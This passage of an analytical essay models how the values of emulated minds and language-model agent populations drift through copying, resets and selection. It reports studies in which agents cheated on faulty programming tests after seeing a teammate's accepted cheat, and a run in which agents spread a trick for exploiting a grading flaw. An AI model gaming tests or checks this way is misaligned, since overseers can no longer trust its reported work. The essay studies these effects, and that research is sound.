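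An emulation might also learn by rules that are slightly wrong. According to the memo, small chemical differences can affect how people learn and feel. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and common antidepressants alter how people process emotions. An emulation with faulty rules might at first seem like the original person with somewhat different moods and learning habits. Over time, it might enter states that no biological brain could reach.

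Some errors would change only the pace of drift. If each encounter replaced 2 per cent of a mind's experience instead of 1 per cent, chance would bring the group to fixation four times as fast. Other errors would push the minds in a particular direction. If faulty rules made each mind less trusting by a thousandth of a standard deviation per subjective year, a test lasting one subjective year would not detect the change. After a thousand subjective years, the shift would be one standard deviation, about twice the average change in personality that Damian and colleagues measured between the ages of 16 and 66.

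Human groups offer no precedent for this, because none has learned for centuries by rules that differ from those of every other human brain. The hundred minds would probably all run on the same software, so the error would push them all the same way. Two groups running the same software would also move away from human values together, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

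## Copying, restoring and deleting minds as a new kind of replacement

So far, nobody has joined, left or died in the group of a hundred emulated minds. But whoever controls the hardware can give the group any rate of turnover by copying minds, deleting them or restoring earlier versions.

The replacement view can predict almost anything, depending on how the owner replaces minds. If the same hundred minds run at 1,000 times human speed for a calendar year, their culture should hardly change. If the owner replaces every mind once per subjective day, the group turns over 365,000 times, as often as human generations would in about nine million years. But if the owner deletes every mind each evening and starts the same saved versions each morning, the culture stays the same, because the new minds are identical to the ones they replace. The replacement view therefore has to account for which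 minds the owner picks as well as how often minds are replaced.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a whole society that works this way. Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap and markets are competitive, then applies standard results from economics and other fields. In the resulting scenario, most minds running at any time are temporary copies, and most are near the age of peak productivity, which Hanson puts at 50 subjective years or more. No data on emulated minds support these forecasts, but the forecasts suggest which kinds of copying an owner would have a reason to pay for.

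### A thousand copies of one mind

A town made up of a thousand copies of one mind starts with a single set of habits. If the original nods in greeting, all the copies nod. At the rates assumed earlier for the village, a town of 1,000 strangers, each with their own habits, would need about 550 years to become that uniform by chance.

Replacing 1,000 different minds with 1,000 copies of one is the most extreme founder effect possible. Deffner and colleagues' formula gives an effective population size of about 1 for that step. Every expression the chosen mind used survives, and the rest disappear.

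The copies will also tend to react alike. If their changes of outlook had a correlation of 0.9, the average outlook of a thousand copies would shift by about 95 per cent as much as a typical copy's, compared with about 3 per cent for a thousand people changing independently. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it would probably be very high just after copying and fall as the copies took different jobs and met different people.

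*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of how long institutions could preserve their values, suggests having many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently, then following the majority. A vote among copies can remove random errors, but not an error that they all inherited from the original.

Hanson expects owners usually to copy whole teams, which keeps the variety within each team. The members would mostly come from different original people, since two copies of one person in the same social setting complicate relationships. Variety in the wider society would still be narrow. Hanson calls all the copies of one human a clan, and expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most wages. Most of the paid workforce would then descend from about 1,000 people, however many millions of minds were running.

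Hanson also predicts that newly copied teams will quickly form distinct cultures. If so, they would be a cleaner test of drift than any human settlement, because two copies of a team start with the same members, memories and split between nodding and waving. If they also do the same work and hear the same news, any later difference between them has to come from chance, unless they make themselves different on purpose. Hanson expects friends to keep their relationships distinctive as a sign of loyalty, so some teams might do this.

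For jobs that need large numbers of similar workers, Hanson expects teams that start together, socialise mainly among themselves, almost never break up, and end or retire together. A team's customs will end with it unless the owner starts the next team from a copy made late in the team's life, or the members pass the customs on to others.

### Copies that last a day

Hanson calls a temporary copy of an emulated mind a spur. The mind makes the spur at the start of a working day, and the spur ends or retires before the day is over. Many of the tasks spurs do take about an hour. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, and Hanson expects them to do most of the work, but nobody keeps what they learn.

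Suppose that spurs account for 90 per cent of the time lived by the hundred minds and their copies. Together they still live 100,000 person-years per calendar year, but only 10,000 of those are lived by minds that will remember them. Each lasting mind accumulates 100 subjective years per calendar year instead of 1,000. On both the interaction view and the experience view, total lived time would therefore greatly overstate the group's cultural change.

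A conversation between two spurs affects neither for longer than a day, and Hanson expects spurs to deal mostly with one another. When a spur talks with a lasting mind, only the lasting mind can be affected for longer. Spurs can still pass on some culture through the work they leave behind, such as a new expression in a report or a persuasive argument in a message, but owners could restrict this too. In one of Hanson's examples, two minds each put a spur into a sealed computation that returns only a yes or no, so that one can show the other that it would agree if it knew a secret. Any slang the two spurs invented there could not spread to other minds.

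### Going back to a saved state

Hanson estimates that emulated minds could afford to save a complete copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman had already explored what owners could do with such copies. People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored, so an owner could find the saved state in which a mind works best, start a copy of it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over.

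The same procedure can preserve values. The owner tests a saved state thoroughly, including in staged situations, to learn whom it is loyal to. Copies then work for a short time before fresh copies of the same state replace them, so their loyalties have little time to change. Shulman imagines an army, a civil service or a police force staffed this way. Two countries that distrust each other could also enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams that include copies loyal to each side. Regular resets would keep the inspectors from taking home secrets unrelated to the treaty.

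Restoring a mind to a saved state sharply limits its drift. If a mind's outlook moves by random steps of constant size, its typical distance from the starting point after a thousand years is about 190 times its distance after ten days. A mind restored every ten days never accumulates more than ten days of drift. A billion copies that each work for one day live through 2.7 million years in total, but none accumulates more than one day of drift.

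Resetting a mind to a saved version erases everything it has learned since the save. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests letting one copy learn what the task requires, saving it again, and making the working copies from the new version. But the new version keeps any change of values that came with the learning. If an owner saves a new version after each week of training and always continues from the latest, the fifty-second version has had a full year to drift. For minds that their owner keeps resetting, the relevant lived time is therefore that between the original scan and the latest saved version, however many copies have run in between.

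*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that institutions could not act competently if they constantly reset every mind. It proposes letting some minds gain experience while more recently reset ones check their work, and waking a fully reset mind for important decisions. In the interaction model, a little contact with restored minds could be enough to control random drift. Suppose one in every hundred encounters in the group of a hundred is with a mind fresh from the archive, and each encounter still replaces 1 per cent of a mind's experience. In the earlier formula for outside contact, m and ε are then both 0.01 and N is 100, so the expected squared gap from the archived culture is 1/(1 + 200), or about a two-hundredth, of what it would be in isolation. This contact would not stop a practice the group preferred from spreading if its users were more than about 1 per cent likelier than others to serve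 as models.

The restored mind also has to learn what has happened since it was saved, and its opinion may depend on how others brief it. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests waking several copies, giving them the evidence in different orders, and checking whether they agree. But it acknowledges that these methods can block changes that come from learning and reflection. If the minds had come to see that a custom was cruel, a reset would undo that too.

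### Copying some minds more than others

An owner who copies some minds more often than others is selecting among them. Suppose ten of the owner's hundred minds hold a norm, such as the belief that it is acceptable for a copy to end when its task is finished. In each round, the owner replaces every mind that holds the norm with two copies and every other mind with one, then deletes minds at random until a hundred remain. The norm tends to spread even though no mind changes its opinion.

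| Round | Expected number who hold the norm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 31 |
| 3 | 47 |
| 5 | 78 |
| 7 | 93 |
| 10 | 99 |

Each round doubles the ratio of minds that hold the norm to minds that don't. The ratio starts at 1 to 9 and reaches 1,024 to 9 after ten rounds, when about 99 per cent of minds hold the norm. In the calculation that separates turnover from within-person change, turnover accounts for all of this increase.

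If each round is a human generation, ten rounds take about 250 years. For minds running 1,000 times faster than people, with one round per subjective day, ten rounds take about 14 minutes. In a group large enough for chance to matter little, copying the norm's holders just 1 per cent more often would have the same effect in about 700 rounds, or 17 hours.

The owner can spread the norm without knowing about it. If the ten minds who hold it are also the best programmers, an owner who wants good programmers will copy them, and the norm with them. Geneticists call it hitchhiking when a gene with no advantage of its own spreads because it lies close to a useful one. Sexual reproduction gradually separates the two genes, but copying a whole mind keeps all its habits together. A norm could therefore take over a group even though nobody chose it or found it persuasive.

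Shulman describes a more drastic kind of selection, in which an owner could teach thousands or millions of copies of one mind by different methods, use the best performers to build the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. The owner could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery, and keep the few changes that raised productivity. If a single copy became the template, any value it had picked up during the experiment would spread to all its successors in one step.

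### When old minds retire

Even an owner who never resets minds may have to replace old ones. Hanson expects minds to become less flexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, so that within a few subjective centuries they can no longer compete with younger ones. MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) gives a shorter useful career, perhaps one subjective century. At 1,000 times human speed, one century takes about five weeks and three take less than four months, so an owner would replace the workforce roughly three to ten times per calendar year.

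In Hanson's scenario, retired minds keep running, but much more slowly, which is cheaper. If they slowed to human speed, working minds would find them as hard to talk to as ordinary people. The old culture would survive among the retirees but have little influence on the new one.

The effect of this turnover depends on where the newcomers come from. A newcomer from the archive, unlike a young person today, may have formed its values before the retiring mind's career began. In that case, replacement would pull the culture back towards an earlier state. Hanson expects owners to train one young mind and make many copies of it, so a whole cohort could share one upbringing, along with any odd opinion that a teacher passed on.

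The computer scientist Daniel Lemire doubts that old minds would need to retire at all. In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015), he points out that some mental decline in old people comes from physical damage, such as the loss of neurons, which software would not suffer. Programmers have also updated some old software heavily without making it rigid. Linux, the core of the operating system on Android phones, has more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers, and Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than the first version. It stays flexible because programmers can replace one part without disturbing the others. Lemire thinks brains work in a similar way, and expects older artificial minds to be better than younger ones at most things.

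Hanson's reply, *Why Does Software Rot?*, distinguishes a system's content, which is easy to change without changing the rest, from its architecture, which is not. As more content comes to depend on the architecture, the architecture becomes harder to change. On this account, Linux has lasted because its basic design still suits the problem, and a problem that needed a different design would force programmers to start again.

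An old mind might therefore learn new slang easily while its basic values, on which many other beliefs depend, stayed fixed. That would fit the settled dispositions in the panel surveys. But the software analogy is weak evidence about brains, because programmers can deliberately reorganise a program, and nobody has observed a healthy brain with several centuries of experience. If Hanson is right, long-lived minds would change less and less, and replacement would again become the main source of cultural change. Owners would have little reason to replace experienced minds if Lemire is right, so most cultural change would have to happen within those minds.

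### Would minds agree to a reset?

Shulman thinks some people would accept deletion because of views they already hold about personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which a copy can provide. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Someone who believes the person survives might regard returning to last night's saved state as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as soldiers risk their lives for a country.

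Shulman acknowledges that the survey is limited evidence because it asks about a person who continues as a copy, not one who ends while other copies carry on. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems. It also notes that copies of a person could come into conflict because each may pursue its own happiness.

Hanson suggests that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they begin. That seems reasonable for a copy that lives for an hour, since its views will hardly change in that time. After ten years, a copy may have friends and convictions that the saved version never had, and it may no longer accept the terms. Resetting it to the saved version would also delete its objection, and the restored mind would probably say it still agreed if the owner asked.

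Consent to deletion could also spread without any mind changing its view. If owners preferred to copy minds that accepted deletion, such minds could quickly make up almost the whole group, as the ten-round example shows. Their consent would be sincere, but it would be poor evidence that people in general find resets acceptable.

### Would competition let such rules last?

Shulman expects competition to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. If wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modestly more productive group can outbid another for computing power. A country could ban the deletion of copies, but if economies doubled every few weeks, one without the ban might soon become far more powerful.

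The same pressure could change the superorganisms' own values. Shulman notes that competitors might alter minds in ways that made them more productive but risked changing what they cared about. Groups that refused would keep their values but might no longer be able to afford their hardware. Shulman sees this as a reason for superorganisms to try to form a single global authority that could limit competition.

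In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that using only brief copies of one mind would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that do different jobs adapt in different ways, and it may be hard to merge what they learn into one mind. A mind that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson adds that organisms and firms share values internally much more than species and nations do, which suggests that agreement on values becomes harder to maintain at larger scales. Property rights and contracts already let people with different values cooperate easily.

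Each argument seems right for a different kind of work. For a task that takes an hour, deleting the copy afterwards saves money, so competition would favor deletion, which also limits drift. For work that depends on years of experience, a group that let its minds keep learning would outperform one that reset them every day. Competition would therefore tend to keep routine workers close to their saved states, while specialists, and probably the managers who choose which states to save, would keep changing.

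*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution with no serious rivals could safely trade some competence for stability, even if that meant halting technological and philosophical progress. But if people still ran the institution, they could change their minds or die. The paper cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, since most lose power for other reasons. A new owner of a group of emulated minds who had different preferences could change the group's culture in an afternoon by choosing a different saved state, even if the minds had not drifted.

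## Populations of language-model agents as a partial test

Nobody has emulated a human mind, but researchers can already run, copy and delete AI agents by the thousand. Each agent is a large language model (a program that continues text) connected to tools and given a task. Groups of these agents are the only fast, copyable populations that anyone can observe today.

In most of these experiments the same agents take part from beginning to end, so turnover cannot cause change. The model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, also stay fixed while it works, so an encounter can affect an agent later only through text, either in its working context (everything the model receives each time it acts) or in a record that the agents share. The agents therefore resemble emulations with frozen synapses, whose culture could change only through what they wrote down. If a group's habits still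 change, the cause must be the text that reaches the agents or tendencies they share from training.

### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five rounds but did not mention a wider group.

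With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by round 15. Each round has as many two-player games as there are agents, so each agent had played about 30 times by then. Groups of up to 200 agents needed about the same number of rounds.

That is too fast for drift. A memory of five games corresponds to an ε of about 0.2, for which the earlier formula for random copying gives about 600 encounters per agent in a group of 24 and 5,000 in a group of 200. But these agents did not copy at random. In a version with only two letters, agents running Llama 3.1 kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch, which favours whichever letter is already common.

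Chance only partly decided which letter won. Agents with empty memories chose Q and M about equally often, but by their third game 56 per cent chose M, and groups settled on M more often than on Q. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that such biases strengthen as groups grow. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. Their simulations used each model's measured choice probabilities instead of running the model every time.

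Drift is easier to see when the game offers no reward. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) uses the same updating rule as Blythe and Croft and, if each message carries one word, gets the same formula for the time to agreement. Groups of eight agents running GPT-4o sometimes settled on "Dog" and sometimes on "Cat", while groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat". Small groups running the same model can therefore diverge by chance, but large ones will tend to end up alike.

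Critics of the original experiment have suggested that the models may simply have learned the naming game from their training data. The researchers' *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points to the collective bias, which appeared even when single agents had no preference. A more important limit here is that groups normally kept a name indefinitely once they had agreed on it, so the games measure how fast conventions form but not how fast they change afterwards.

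### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a norm instead of a name. Across 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents built on six commercial models worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests and to report tasks they could not complete. Some cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

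Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the team's record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. For a cleaner comparison, Vaid also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. How easily cheating spreads depends heavily on the model. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent in gpt-5.6-luna, the model used for most of the experiments, and from 9 to 86 per cent in GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

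Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to follow the spread over time. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of influence than the planted records, because Vaid did not assign most of the cheating neighbours at random.

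The spread of cheating is an unplanned change of norms, but it isn't drift in the strict sense, because a cheat has the advantage of passing a test that honest code fails.

Whether the habit lasted depended on how much of the earlier text an agent still had. When the same conversation continued with a new problem and an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem.

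Such habits can spread quickly in clock time. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the grading system, and the trick for exploiting it spread through a shared library and later through direct messages. The run's published timeline gives times to the minute.

### Eight weeks on a forum for agents

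Moltbook is an online forum where AI agents write the posts and comments. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines the forum's first eight weeks. New words spread easily. More than 521 agents adopted "crustafarian", a name for followers of a religion that agents had founded on the site.

The researchers estimated each word's meaning from the words around it and measured how far that meaning moved from week to week. Meanings moved about twice as far on Moltbook as on Reddit. For the 200 words that moved most, the researchers then correlated the size of each movement with the size of the next. The average correlation was 0.313 on Reddit and 0.622 on PTT, a Taiwanese forum whose posts they compared month by month. On Moltbook it was 0.167, and shuffling the order of the weeks produced similar values (p = 0.41). Lin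 and colleagues conclude that words can spread among agents without the community developing a lasting memory of their meanings, possibly because the models' parameters are fixed.

This null result is weaker evidence than it looks. A newly founded Reddit community had a correlation of only 0.082 in its first eight weeks, which was lower than Moltbook's but statistically significant. When the researchers cut the PTT data down to as few periods as Moltbook had, PTT's correlation fell to 0.039. The measure also covers only the size of each movement, so it could miss a meaning that moved steadily in one direction. Finally, Moltbook is open, so agents join, leave and may switch to another model, any of which could make meanings move.

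A different test on the same forum also found little influence. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, compared the posts that agents wrote before and after commenting on somebody else's post. The agents' later posts moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day. Agents also didn't move towards the kinds of post that had earned them the most votes. By contrast, *MoltNet* (2026) reports that most of the forum's communities had recognisable posting styles and that agents objected to posts that broke local norms. Agents could match a community's style and object to breaches of its norms just by reading its recent posts, without changing in any lasting way.

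In the interaction model's terms, agents in the naming game have a large ε and agents on Moltbook seem to have one close to zero, although both run on fixed parameters. This is probably because the game's prompt lists an agent's past encounters every time it acts, whereas a Moltbook agent may write its next post without seeing its past encounters.

### Rounds, posts and weeks

The researchers measured time in different units, and some varied how long an encounter influenced an agent. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had groups of 16 agents play up to 1,600 naming games on eight networks, with a memory of 2, 5 or 10 games.

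| Study | Unit of time | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | Rounds of games | Group size and number of names |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | Single games | Length of memory and shape of network |
| Vaid | Rounds of submissions | What the shared record showed, and how much text carried over |
| Lin and colleagues | Calendar weeks or months | Nothing (they compared existing forums) |
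| Li and colleagues | Days, and posts before and after a comment | Nothing (they observed one forum) |

In decentralised networks, a longer memory made Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's groups settle on a convention more slowly, as the interaction view predicts if remembering more makes each new encounter count for less. In centralised networks, a longer memory made them settle faster, but on several local conventions instead of a single shared one. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents formed coalitions and returned favours only if they kept their memories from one run to the next.

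None of these studies varied calendar time separately from the number of encounters. Doing so would make no difference for most such agents, because they compute only when prompted. A month's pause between two rounds leaves an agent unchanged unless the next prompt contains news from outside.

Separating encounters from lived experience is harder. In the closest attempt, Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat, labeled either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 cheated when it was labeled as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it was labeled as their own. A label in a file is a poor substitute for having lived through something, but the small difference suggests that the interaction and experience views are nearly the same for these agents, since encounters and experiences both reach them as text. A better test would fix the number of messages between agents and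 vary how much solitary work builds up in each agent's context.

### What carries over to emulated minds

An emulated mind that learned as people do would keep some trace of an encounter after it stopped thinking about it. Language-model agents with fixed parameters cannot do this, so they are a better guide to emulations whose owner resets them every day than to a hundred emulations that remember a thousand years.

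Populations of language-model agents do show that written records can keep a dispute going without lasting change in any individual. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world, a text at step 2,603 ordered everyone to report to a command hub. Other agents answered with manifestos for independence, and at step 2,790 a new text again demanded obedience. Agents live for at most 100 steps, so none could have been alive for both orders. In runs where agents could write texts but not read existing ones, they helped one another less and were more aggressive.

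Another problem is that shared training can produce agreement with hardly any influence between agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) repeated the naming game with newer models and found that six of them agreed on a name within 50 games, the earliest point at which its test could detect agreement. In the five for which it kept records, all of the first 20 games were matches, although random choices would match only one time in ten. Scans of a hundred different people would share human nature but not a detailed upbringing, so chance and personal differences should matter more among them than among the agents. A thousand copies of one mind would be much more like the agents.

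Developers also replace whole models every few months, which is a kind of generational turnover. Unlike a human generation, a new version can replace every member of a group at once. The effect on the group's behavior may be large. *Emergence World*, a company study by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), ran five simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In the town running Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived and none committed a crime. In the town running Grok 4.1 Fast, violence and arson spread and all ten agents were dead within four days. Repeated runs with the same model had broadly similar outcomes.

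Those models came from different companies, but versions from one developer can differ sharply too. Ashery and colleagues tested what share of a group had to be stubborn agents to overturn an established name. The share ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 to 67 per cent with Llama 2, while groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker of two names without any stubborn agents. Meta released all three within about a year.

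Even the direction of change over generations can depend on the model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the more successful half of the agents in each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those running GPT-4o.

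A group of agents could therefore go through thousands of rounds with little lasting change and then change abruptly when its owner installed a new model. How much of the old culture survived would depend on what the new agents read and how they responded to it. Researchers could measure this by keeping a group's records and replacing only the model. The old culture might also survive if developers trained the next model on the earlier agents' writing. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that entered a training set this way would have lasting effects.
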